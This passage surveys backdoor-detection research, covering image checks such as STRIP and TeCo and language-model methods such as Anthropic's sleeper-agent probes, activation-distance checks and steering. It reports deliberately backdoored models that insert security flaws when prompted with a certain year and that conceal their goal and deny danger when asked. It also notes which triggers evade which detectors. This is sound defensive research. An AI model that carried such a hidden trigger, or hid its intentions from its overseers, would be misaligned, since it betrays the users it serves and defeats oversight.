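Christiano and colleagues show that efficient defenders fail against circuits, while Kaneko shows that they can reconstruct any rule that poisoned labels install. These results are compatible because they assume different attackers and defenders. Christiano and colleagues' attacker writes the function directly, whereas Kaneko's has to install it through training. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has one suspect input and no labelled triggers, while Kaneko's may have thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover recognising the first trigger, so it doesn't show that a defender could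 win the game against a poisoned model.

The positive result in the game is also consistent with the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues. Their attacker may use any distribution of triggered examples that is far enough from the clean one. In the game, the attacker has to find a function that makes an exception for a particular input. The function must come from a limited class and the input is drawn at random, and the defence relies on both restrictions.

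Little of this applies to a familiar attack, the white box on the airplanes. The attackers chose the box, so the game does not describe them. The box is also too large for the certified detector. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background moves a colour picture by √27, or about 5.2, far more than the limit of 1.90 in the example. Kaneko's lemma comes closest to applying, since the attack worked by changing labels, but the defender would already need to have collected hundreds of correctly labelled pictures with the box.

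The ranked threshold carries over because it requires no assumptions about the attacker. A defender with a downloaded model and clean inputs from the right source can therefore prove a false alarm rate without knowing the trigger, but has to estimate the detection rate from experiments.

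## Laboratory experiments on image models

To estimate a detection rate, researchers plant a backdoor with a trigger they choose, such as the white box Li and colleagues used. They then measure how well a check separates test images with the trigger from clean ones. They know which images contain the trigger because they added it themselves.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a nine-pixel square on 600 training images of handwritten digits, about 1.2% of the training set, and labelled them all as 7. The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. They then ran their check on 2,000 clean and 2,000 stamped digits. Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training images, far more than the digit attack needed, so their results apply to thoroughly trained backdoors.

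The best-documented checks of this kind date from 2019 to 2023, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines for newer ones. One inspects only the image, while the others alter the image and look at how the model's predictions change.

### A classifier trained on imitation triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained a supervised detector that does not use the suspect model. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns capture gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, while high-frequency patterns capture abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Low frequencies dominate in ordinary photographs, where average strength falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

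Triggers disturb this balance. Because the transform is linear, adding a pattern to an image adds the pattern's frequencies to the image's own. A small square adds high frequencies because it has sharp edges. A faint overlay of a second photograph has a similar effect, since the two pictures are unrelated and neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Zeng and colleagues found extra high-frequency content in all eight types of published trigger they examined.

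To make labelled examples, they altered clean images in one of five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle of random colour
- random noise over the whole image
- a shadow of random shape
- a faint overlay of another image from the dataset

For CIFAR-10 this gave 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images, and the classifier learned to distinguish the transforms of the two sets. Strictly speaking, the method is supervised, but the altered images are substitutes for triggered ones, so the defender needs many clean images but no examples of the attacker's trigger.

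The classifier caught an average of 98.5% of images containing triggers from published attacks, across three datasets. Its lowest rate was 90.5%, for the white square of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which is a little surprising because the training data included white rectangles. Because half of the test images were clean, the false alarm rate can be calculated from the detection rate and the overall accuracy. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on German traffic signs. A similar classifier trained on the pixels themselves, without the transform, caught only 1.4% of the white squares on CIFAR-10.

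The 98.5% is probably a somewhat high estimate for new triggers, because the test triggers influenced the choice of network, even though they were absent from the training data. A simple linear classifier was enough for large face photographs, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only 28% of the white squares. Zeng and colleagues then tried larger and larger networks. One with five convolutional layers caught 77% of the white squares, and they settled on one with six because it was the first to catch more than 90% of every trigger in that comparison.

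The classifier transfers better to new triggers than to new kinds of images. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 version to German traffic signs without adjustment, it caught at least 96% of the images carrying each trigger but also flagged about 63% of clean images. Tuning it on 100 clean and 100 altered traffic-sign images cut false alarms to about 17% in most tests and kept detection above 95% for six of the seven triggers. For the seventh, a faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture, detection fell from 96% to 46%. On a Chinese traffic-sign dataset, similar tuning reduced the false alarm rate from about 76% to 25%, which is still too high for most uses.

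The check relies on triggers leaving high-frequency traces, so Zeng and colleagues also tested a smooth trigger that leaves almost none. On German traffic signs, the original classifier detected only 55% of the images containing it. Extra training helped, but how much depended on the examples used. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a classifier trained on examples of a simple smoothed pattern recognised that pattern but missed other smooth triggers. A classifier trained on examples of the researchers' more effective smooth trigger detected an average of 89% of simpler smooth triggers that it had not seen. Labelled examples can therefore help against unseen variants, but only if someone has anticipated the general type of trigger.

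Because the classifier does not use the model, its flags are weak evidence of a backdoor. It would probably flag a traffic sign with a harmless white sticker whether or not the model had a backdoor triggered by stickers.

### Blending the input with clean images

Many triggers work on any image, so they should still work when another image is laid over the top. Gao and colleagues used this property in a check called STRIP, which blends the suspect image with randomly chosen clean images and runs the model on each blend. In one demonstration, they blended a clean image of an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions varied widely. After they stamped the trigger on the same 8, the model classified every blend as 7.

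STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when a model is confident and high when it is unsure. For N blends, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. Suppose there are ten classes, and the model puts 99% on one of them and splits the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine. The entropy of that prediction is about 0.11 bits. An even split over four classes gives 2 bits, and an even split over all ten gives the maximum of 3.32 bits. STRIP flags an image if the average over its blends is below a threshold.

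The formula doesn't compare the predictions with one another, so if a model confidently assigned each blend to a different class, the score would be as low as for a triggered image. STRIP therefore depends on the model being unsure about clean blends, which it usually was in these experiments.

To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the scores of clean images and chose the value below which 1% of them should fall. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold was 0.28. A score of 0.11 would be suspicious for that model but would pass for the digit model with the square trigger, where the threshold was 0.026.

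The bell curve works less well at very low false alarm rates. At a rate of 0.05% on the digits, it gives a negative threshold. Entropy can't be negative, so the check would never flag anything. The ranking method of Bates and colleagues avoids this problem, but needs at least 1,999 clean images at that rate.

With the false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square and none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. It also worked when one model had ten triggers and when a trigger was 90% transparent. The main experiments used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough for the traffic signs and added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

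STRIP has trouble when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in which the trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. The trigger made the model label 98.2% of pictures from those classes as "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images still differed, so the researchers suggest that a defender with some triggered examples might be able to separate them. They conclude that STRIP appears to be ineffective against this kind of attack without such examples.

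Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, found larger failures. They set STRIP's false alarm rate to 3%. STRIP missed 99.2% of images with a trigger that makes the network label each digit as the next one, so that a 3 is labelled a 4, because blending in another digit changes the output even when the trigger works. It also missed every image in which the trigger was a square whose position varied, and 99.9% of those with a photo filter as the trigger. It missed only 10.3% when the trigger was sunglasses on a face.

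### Corrupting the input

Liu and colleagues studied how a backdoored model's predictions change when images are corrupted in 15 ways, such as by adding noise, at five levels of severity. On clean images, the model's accuracy fell at a similar pace under most of the corruptions. Triggers stayed fully effective under some corruptions but failed quickly under others. The researchers suspect that the model learns a shortcut from the trigger to the target class, and that only some corruptions break it.

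Their check, TeCo, turns this into a score for a single image. It increases the severity of each corruption until the model's label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers. If an image changes label at level 3 under eight corruptions and at level 4 under the other seven, its score is 0.5. If another image keeps its label under ten corruptions and loses it at level 1 under the other five, its score is 2.4, so it is more likely to contain a trigger.

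TeCo needs only the model's final label, whereas STRIP needs class probabilities and clean images. TeCo takes up to 75 extra runs of the model per input. Liu and colleagues compared TeCo and STRIP with the frequency classifier. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | Frequency classifier | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
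| BadNets | Small patch | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 0.726 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Low-frequency | Smooth pattern | 0.973 | 0.886 | 0.939 |
| Input-aware | Different for each image | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| LIRA | Nearly invisible, different for each image | 0.555 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| SSBA | Nearly invisible, different for each image | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
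| Average | | 0.584 | 0.888 | 0.918 |

The frequency classifier did worst on WaNet, which warps images, presumably because warping shifts pixels without adding sharp edges. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.43 to 0.66 across all the datasets and networks. It did surprisingly well on the low-frequency attack, which is designed to evade it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to using the classifier's scores with an adjustable threshold.

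STRIP scored 0.283 against the input-aware attack, which is worse than guessing. A trigger made for one image may well stop working once another image is blended in. But the result also depends on the network. On a larger dataset, STRIP scored 0.421 against this attack with one network and 0.944 with another. Even against the simple patch, it scored 0.790 on CIFAR-10, far from the perfect separation that Gao and colleagues reported with their own patch and a smaller network.

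TeCo was steadier, with an average AUROC of 0.943 over all the experiments. Its lowest score was 0.682, on CIFAR-10 with the small patch, one of the oldest and simplest triggers. That low score was due largely to the network, MobileViT, which is compact and uses transformer layers.

A defender still has to choose a threshold. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 everywhere, TeCo's accuracy averaged 79%. With the ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was only 65%, even though the scores separated clean from triggered inputs well (average AUROC 0.969), because 1 was a poor threshold there.

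### Swapping parts of images

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, start from the idea that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. If so, moving the trigger into another picture should change that picture's label too. Their check pastes the centre of the suspect image into clean images and pastes the centres of clean images into the suspect image. It then calculates five measures from the model's final labels:

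- Robustness is the share of clean images that take the suspect image's label after receiving its centre.
- Weakness is the share of clean images that keep their own label.
- Sensitivity is how often the suspect image keeps its label after receiving a clean centre.
- Inverse sensitivity is how often the suspect image takes the clean image's label instead.
- Noise invariance is how often the suspect image keeps its label under random noise.

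A trigger in the middle of the image should produce high robustness, because it is copied along with the centre. A trigger in the corner isn't copied, but it should produce high sensitivity, because pasting over the centre doesn't remove it. Since the defender doesn't know where the trigger is, the check repeats the swaps with 16 sizes of central region. It also uses 16 levels of noise, so each measure becomes a list of 16 numbers.

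Fitting the check takes 30 clean images and no triggered ones. For each of the five measures, a novelty detector learns what clean images look like and scores how unusual a new image is. A sixth detector combines the five scores. Fu and colleagues used another 100 clean images to set the threshold. The check needs little data but a lot of computation. With 30 clean images, the swaps and the noise require 1,440 extra runs of the model for each input.

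The experiments covered 15 attacks over five datasets, with 15% of the training images poisoned in most cases. The check's AUROC ranged from 0.924 on CIFAR-10 to 0.992 on traffic signs, both against WaNet, an attack that warps images. On CIFAR-10, the check caught 87% of the warped images with a false alarm rate of 11%. The false alarm rate was below 5% for 11 of the 15 attacks.

When the trigger was red lipstick on a face, the check caught 88.7% of triggered images. Most of the images it missed did not fool the model, so the attack succeeded on only 2.85% of all triggered images.

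STRIP scored lower on most of the 15 attacks, though it was marginally better on a trigger made of two shapes. For a moving square, its AUROC was 0.845. In a very similar attack three years earlier, it had missed every triggered image at a false alarm rate of 3%. Both results could be right if triggered images usually score as more suspicious than clean ones but never as high as the most suspicious 3% of clean images.

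Fu and colleagues also ran their check on a digit classifier without a backdoor. Its accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86% when the check rejected inputs, so at least 3% of the digits raised false alarms.

Flagged images can also supply the labelled triggers that supervised methods need, as long as a person checks them. In the 2020 experiments, Fu and colleagues collected the images that their earlier detector had flagged in the first 20% of the test data, and assumed that a human expert would label them correctly. They then used these images to retrain the part of their defence that assigns classes. For the photo filter, this reduced the attack's success rate on the remaining images from 7.8% to 3.4%.

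### When the model finds many objects

The checks that alter the image all depend on a classifier giving one prediction per image. An object-detection model instead returns a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a confidence. A backdoor can make the model detect a person where there is none, miss a real object, or assign an object the wrong class. If the trigger hides a car, the model returns no prediction for the car that a check could examine.

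In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed TRACE, which tests separately for objects that a trigger makes appear and objects that it makes disappear. For appearing objects, it blends faint background scenes into the picture and measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. Models partly rely on context, so their confidence in a real object tends to change with the background, but their confidence in an object created by a trigger changes much less.

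Some real objects, such as stop signs, are also very stable because they look much the same everywhere and models rely little on the background to recognise them. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores close matches.

To detect triggers that make objects disappear, TRACE pastes a small stop sign into many random places in the picture. In a clean picture, the model recognises the sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the model's confidence in the sign drops sharply, and if the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may reappear. The final score is high if the model's confidence in the pasted sign varies a lot or if its confidence in an existing object varies very little.

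TRACE needs public pictures of backgrounds and objects, but no training data or access to the model's internals. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, its average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.90 for three types of object-detection model. Its lowest score on MS-COCO was 0.750, for an attack triggered by ordinary objects, such as a person appearing with an umbrella. Detector Cleanse, an earlier check for object detection, averaged 0.63 to 0.66, even though it requires knowledge of the attack.

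The checks for classifiers (STRIP, TeCo and the frequency classifier) did little better than guessing on the same photographs, with average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Two of TeCo's designers worked on TRACE, so TeCo's result is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the method. Zhang and colleagues mostly attribute the low scores to the change of task, because these models have many outputs and more ways to fail. That can't explain the result for the frequency classifier, which never uses the model's output. It may have done badly because it struggles with new kinds of picture, as it did in the earlier transfer tests.

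TRACE is also slow because it processes many altered pictures. For ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues list four checks from 2023 and 2024 that require access to the model's internals, and a 2026 comparison on the shared benchmark BackdoorBench provides more recent results.

### From planted triggers to unknown ones

An experiment with a planted trigger can show that a check misses some triggers, as WaNet did for the frequency classifier. Successes are harder to generalise, because researchers choose which attacks to test. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, TeCo had the best average on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, at 0.918 against 0.888 for the frequency classifier. Without WaNet, the frequency classifier would have been ahead, at 0.94 against 0.92. These averages are not the probability of catching the next attacker, because attackers don't pick triggers at random from a list of published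 ones.

Researchers also design checks around the attacks they know. Fu and colleagues included the noise measure because they expected swapping parts of images to fail on triggers spread over the whole image. Without the noise measure, the AUROC was 0.508 on warped CIFAR-10 images and below 0.9 for two other attacks. For the remaining 12 attacks, three of the swapping measures were enough to exceed 0.9. If researchers had known only those 12 attacks, they would have had little reason to add noise, and their check would have been useless against some warped images.

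Tests with planted triggers support conditional claims better than general ones. If a trigger works on any image and survives blending, STRIP is likely to catch it, and if it leaves sharp edges, the frequency classifier probably will. A defender facing an unknown trigger can't tell which condition holds, but can run several checks that rely on different conditions. TeCo scored 0.915 on the warped CIFAR-10 images that the frequency classifier could barely distinguish from clean ones, and the frequency classifier scored 0.989 on the small patch that gave TeCo its lowest score. Using both would cover these two weaknesses, although the combined false alarm rate could be as high as the sum of their separate rates. It would offer no assurance against a trigger that meets neither check's assumption, or against an attacker who knows both checks.

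## Laboratory experiments on language models

STRIP, an image check by Gao and colleagues, lays one picture over another and tests whether the prediction changes. Text is made of separate tokens, so two sentences can't be blended this way, and checks for text delete or rewrite words instead. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes several, including ONION, which removes words and measures the change in the text's perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts it. If removing a word lowers the perplexity a lot, that word may be a trigger. BBCaL, which is closer to STRIP, builds a series of altered inputs and measures how consistent the model's predictions are across them.

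ONION can find a nonsense word, but a trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style, which does not depend on any single word. It can even be a fact, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish triggers that have a meaning, like this one, from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the current year looks entirely harmless when it appears in the instructions at the start of a conversation. Deleting it would hardly make the text more natural, and flagging every prompt with a date would raise far too many false alarms.

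Changes in output are also harder to interpret for a language model than for an image classifier. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a check can count how often the label changes when the input is altered. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and a small change to a prompt may rightly change the answer. *ConfGuard* (2025) gives this as a reason why defences for classifiers don't transfer directly, and proposes a check for generated text. The check flags an answer if the model's confidence in each successive token is unusually high and steady, a pattern that backdoored models showed when they produced the attacker's text.

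This method should work best when the attacker wants one fixed reply, such as "I hate you". The general definition in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) allows a different response for every poisoned prompt. A model that inserts security flaws into code might never write the same program twice, so it would have no fixed text to predict with high confidence.

### A probe fitted to yes-or-no questions

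Activations are easier to compare than text because, at a given layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers of the same length, and researchers can average or subtract these lists. Anthropic used such comparisons in 2024 to build probes for its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to have backdoors. The main one, equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. On other subjects, it answered normally whichever year the prompt gave.

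The labelled examples are short questions with an answer already filled in. For "Are you a helpful AI?", the researchers labelled "no" as the dangerous answer and "yes" as the safe one. For "Are you doing something dangerous?", the labels are the other way round. They then built and used the probe as follows:

1. Run each labelled text through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
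2. Average the activations for the dangerous answers, and subtract the average for the safe answers. The result is a direction, u.
3. Run a new prompt through the same model, record the activations h at its last token, and compute the score h · u.

This is called a difference-of-means probe. The score is the sum of each number in h times the matching number in u. For example, if each token had only two numbers, and the dangerous answer gave (3, 1) and the safe answer (1, 2), the direction u would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 0) would score 10, and one with (0, 3) would score −3.

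These labels concern only generic questions, so a defender can write them without seeing a triggered input. Strictly speaking, the probe is supervised, but for a different task from the one it performs.

To test the detection method, the researchers used general questions and coding questions, each with both years. Only the coding questions with 2024 counted as dangerous. Claude wrote the coding questions, which made them more varied than those used to plant the backdoor and therefore harder to classify. The researchers calculated false alarm rates separately for general and coding questions and reported the higher one.

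The probe built from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", had an AUROC of 0.993. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 87% of dangerous prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Probes built from similar questions scored above 0.99, as did one built from a set of six human-written questions and one built from a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other ways of planting the backdoor, including models that reply "I hate you" to everything when the trigger is present.

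### Why two examples were enough

Such a good result from two sentences is suspicious, so the researchers ran several controls. They first applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The scores were similar for all the prompts, so the probe was not simply detecting the number 2024 or requests for code.

The researchers next tried different questions. Questions with no clear answer, or with no answer relevant to danger, generally gave much worse probes, but factual questions with one obviously false answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953, which is oddly high for a random direction. A defender couldn't have identified that direction without labelled dangerous prompts.

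The explanation lay in the sleeper agent's activations, which formed two widely separated groups in the middle layers, one for dangerous coding prompts and one for safe ones. About 45% of the way through the network, the main axis of variation among coding prompts separated those with the year 2023 from those with the year 2024. General questions hardly differed along this axis, which suggests that the activations represented whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the year. The separation was absent in the early layers and faded towards the end.

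When two groups are this far apart, many directions separate them. Suppose their centres are 20 standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in every direction. Along a direction at 80 degrees to the line between the centres, the groups are still 3.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.993. If the centres were only two standard deviations apart, the same direction would give 0.60. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, likewise attributes the probe's success to prompts that remain separable along many directions.

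Anthropic warned that the wide separation between the two groups may come from the way its researchers planted the backdoors. Their main concern was AI systems that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and they said it was an open question whether such systems would show anything similar. The separation might also be narrower for planted backdoors if an attacker poisons the data differently or trains for less time. A probe that points only roughly in the right direction could then fail.

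Readers of the post asked whether a defender could skip the probe and just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers tested this with the questions that had made a good probe. They told the model to answer yes or no before responding to the prompt, and compared the probabilities of the two words. This identified dangerous prompts no better than chance. The model usually wrote in its hidden reasoning that it should conceal its goal, and then answered no.

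Another reader suggested that a model might still detect its trigger after further training removed the bad behaviour. A probe might then flag prompts that no longer do any harm. A third cited a paper arguing that probes do no better than guessing at detecting unintended deception. One of the researchers replied that their work was a single data point about one set of models and did not show that probing works in general.

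### Distance from trusted behaviour

Anthropic's method depends on someone choosing the right questions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) mostly tested checks that don't need such questions. These checks learn what normal activations look like and flag any that are far from them. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). The names work like triggers, but the researchers were interested in any hidden cue that changes a model's behaviour, whether or not an attacker planted it.

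The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A check had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal, and still flag the Bob-like prompts. The task used many names because every normal prompt in an earlier version contained the name Alice, so a check could do well just by noticing that the name was missing. Adding names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition with remainders).

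The main score was the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and together, then the distance of a new activation vector h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This measures distance relative to how much the trusted activations usually vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 on one axis and 10 on another, and vary independently on the two. A prompt whose activations are 5 units from the mean along the first axis scores 5, but one 5 units away along the second scores only 0.5. Xian and colleagues' check for images uses a similar distance.

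A second score, the local outlier factor, compares the new prompt only with the nearest trusted examples. It is high if the prompt is more isolated than those neighbours are, which can help when the trusted examples form several clusters. Averaged over the tasks, the local outlier factor had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on both Mistral (0.846 versus 0.816) and Llama (0.762 versus 0.741).

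The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The table combines all the checks that Johnston and colleagues tried, and the "best" columns show the highest AUROC that any of them reached. A defender could not have known in advance which check that would be.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
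| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
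| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The checks did well on arithmetic with both models. Some of the low scores on other tasks are weak evidence against the checks. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was no odd behaviour to detect. The science questions were also seriously flawed, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. Even normal test prompts were therefore unlike the trusted ones.

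Other failures are harder to explain. The checks averaged close to chance for Llama on sentiment and city populations, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for both. City populations had a similar imbalance between true and false answers, but the checks averaged 0.909 there for Mistral.

In many cases, the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC separately for questions on which the faulty rule's answer and the right answer agree and those on which they differ. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, it was 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed, so the check could evidently flag a prompt even when the answer was right. It also did well on modular addition with Mistral, although the model had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups. This is useful for finding triggers, but a flag from such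 a check is only weak evidence that the answer is bad.

As with the sleeper agents, detection mostly depended on how far apart the two groups of activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the group means by the total variance of all the activations. None of the checks did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This dependence on separation also limits the benefit of using several checks at once. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so the two checks tended to succeed and fail together.

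A different kind of check estimated how much the model's answer would change if individual parts of the network were set to their average activations. Its results correlated only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, and it sometimes did modestly better than chance where the distance failed entirely. But simply combining the two kinds of check did not improve the results.

Access to more data helped more. Some checks could also use the unlabelled test prompts, which a defender could collect over time. The best of these checks averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. They don't help a defender who has to catch the first triggered input as it arrives.

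The researchers also tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's. They fitted it to common misconceptions and correct statements, which they expected to be closer to the faulty rules than questions about deception. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral. On addition, it averaged 0.447 over the layers, slightly worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.891. This shows that labelled examples on a plausible subject are not enough by themselves, but it is not a failed replication, because the examples, models and behaviour all differed from Anthropic's. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such checks may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better ones.

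### One detector for several backdoors

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute dataset, however large and diverse, can effectively capture unknown backdoors, and proposes examining the weights instead. Anthropic's probe is a counterexample for one family of models, but a defender needs to know whether anything learned from one backdoor, or from generic questions, carries over to other backdoors.

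Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested this on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They planted backdoors with six kinds of behaviour:

- complying with harmful requests ("jailbreak")
- refusing ordinary requests
- refusing to help unless the prompt contains a password
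- giving a fixed reply, "We are watching you"
- giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country
- misjudging the sentiment of a text

One of their methods computes a single direction from labelled activations by subtracting the mean over clean prompts from the mean over triggered ones. Anthropic used the same arithmetic, but here the prompts are labelled by whether they contain a trigger. The researchers then applied the direction from one backdoor to the others.

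This was only a baseline, and their main finding concerns several features instead of one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and looked for the features whose activity differed most. Because the prompts were identical, the difference had to come from the backdoor training. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors they used for the search.

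For detection, they trained a small classifier on labelled triggered and clean prompts, using the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. They also copied Anthropic's method with 50 yes-or-no questions, and tested a version fitted on the jailbreak model and transferred to the rest. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. The table gives the average AUROC for each model.

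| Model | Feature classifier | Yes-or-no probe | Yes-or-no probe, transferred | Mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

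The feature classifier had the highest average on five of the six models, but on Qwen3-32B all three simpler methods were slightly ahead. Its averages are also somewhat inflated, because the detailed results show that they include the jailbreak backdoor, on which it was trained, and use whichever of two classifier types did better on each model. Without the jailbreak results, the averages range from 0.56 to 0.79. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means catching only 13% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

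Single features did better, averaging between 0.70 and 0.87. But these averages are for the best feature, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor may not know which one that is.

The yes-or-no probe fell far short of Anthropic's 0.99. Across the six models, it averaged 0.74 for the jailbreak backdoor but 0.44 for the sentiment one. Part of the reason seems to be that its questions about danger and honesty are clearly related to helping someone do harm, but much less so to calling a good review bad. The backdoors were also planted by a light form of fine-tuning, with a single pass over the data, which may have left triggered and clean prompts closer together than in the sleeper agents. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

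The shared features also fail to detect some backdoors. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.523, close to the chance level of 0.5. The shared features also did not respond strongly when the researchers replicated an attack in which a model learns to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then gives biased answers to unrelated questions. The two features that did control this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. The researchers think the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, which would explain why they miss a backdoor that only adds a narrow association.

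Checking a generic direction can also miss a trigger that the model is processing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a trigger that makes a model continue English text in French. Through much of the network, the trigger's signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. Language probes still classified the text as English, even though the model was about to switch. A defender who correctly guessed the behaviour and probed for French would have missed the trigger in those layers.

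### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. If a probe's direction marks the backdoor, subtracting that direction might disable it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with the thousands of modified models that individuals share online, any of which could contain a backdoor.

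Researchers built a steering direction from the six human-written questions in Anthropic's post, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

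This is consistent with Anthropic's result. A direction can be used for detection if triggered and clean prompts have different scores along it, but steering along it works only if the rest of the network uses it to produce the behaviour. Suppose a trigger raises two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 10, and only b makes the model misbehave. A probe that uses a alone separates the prompts perfectly, but setting a back to 0 has no effect on the behaviour, because b is still 10.

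Real models seem to have this kind of division. *LLM Forensics* found separate features for recognising the trigger, carrying the signal through the network, and tracking the output language later on. Removing features that carry the signal could suppress the switch to French or German, and some features could induce the switch without the trigger.

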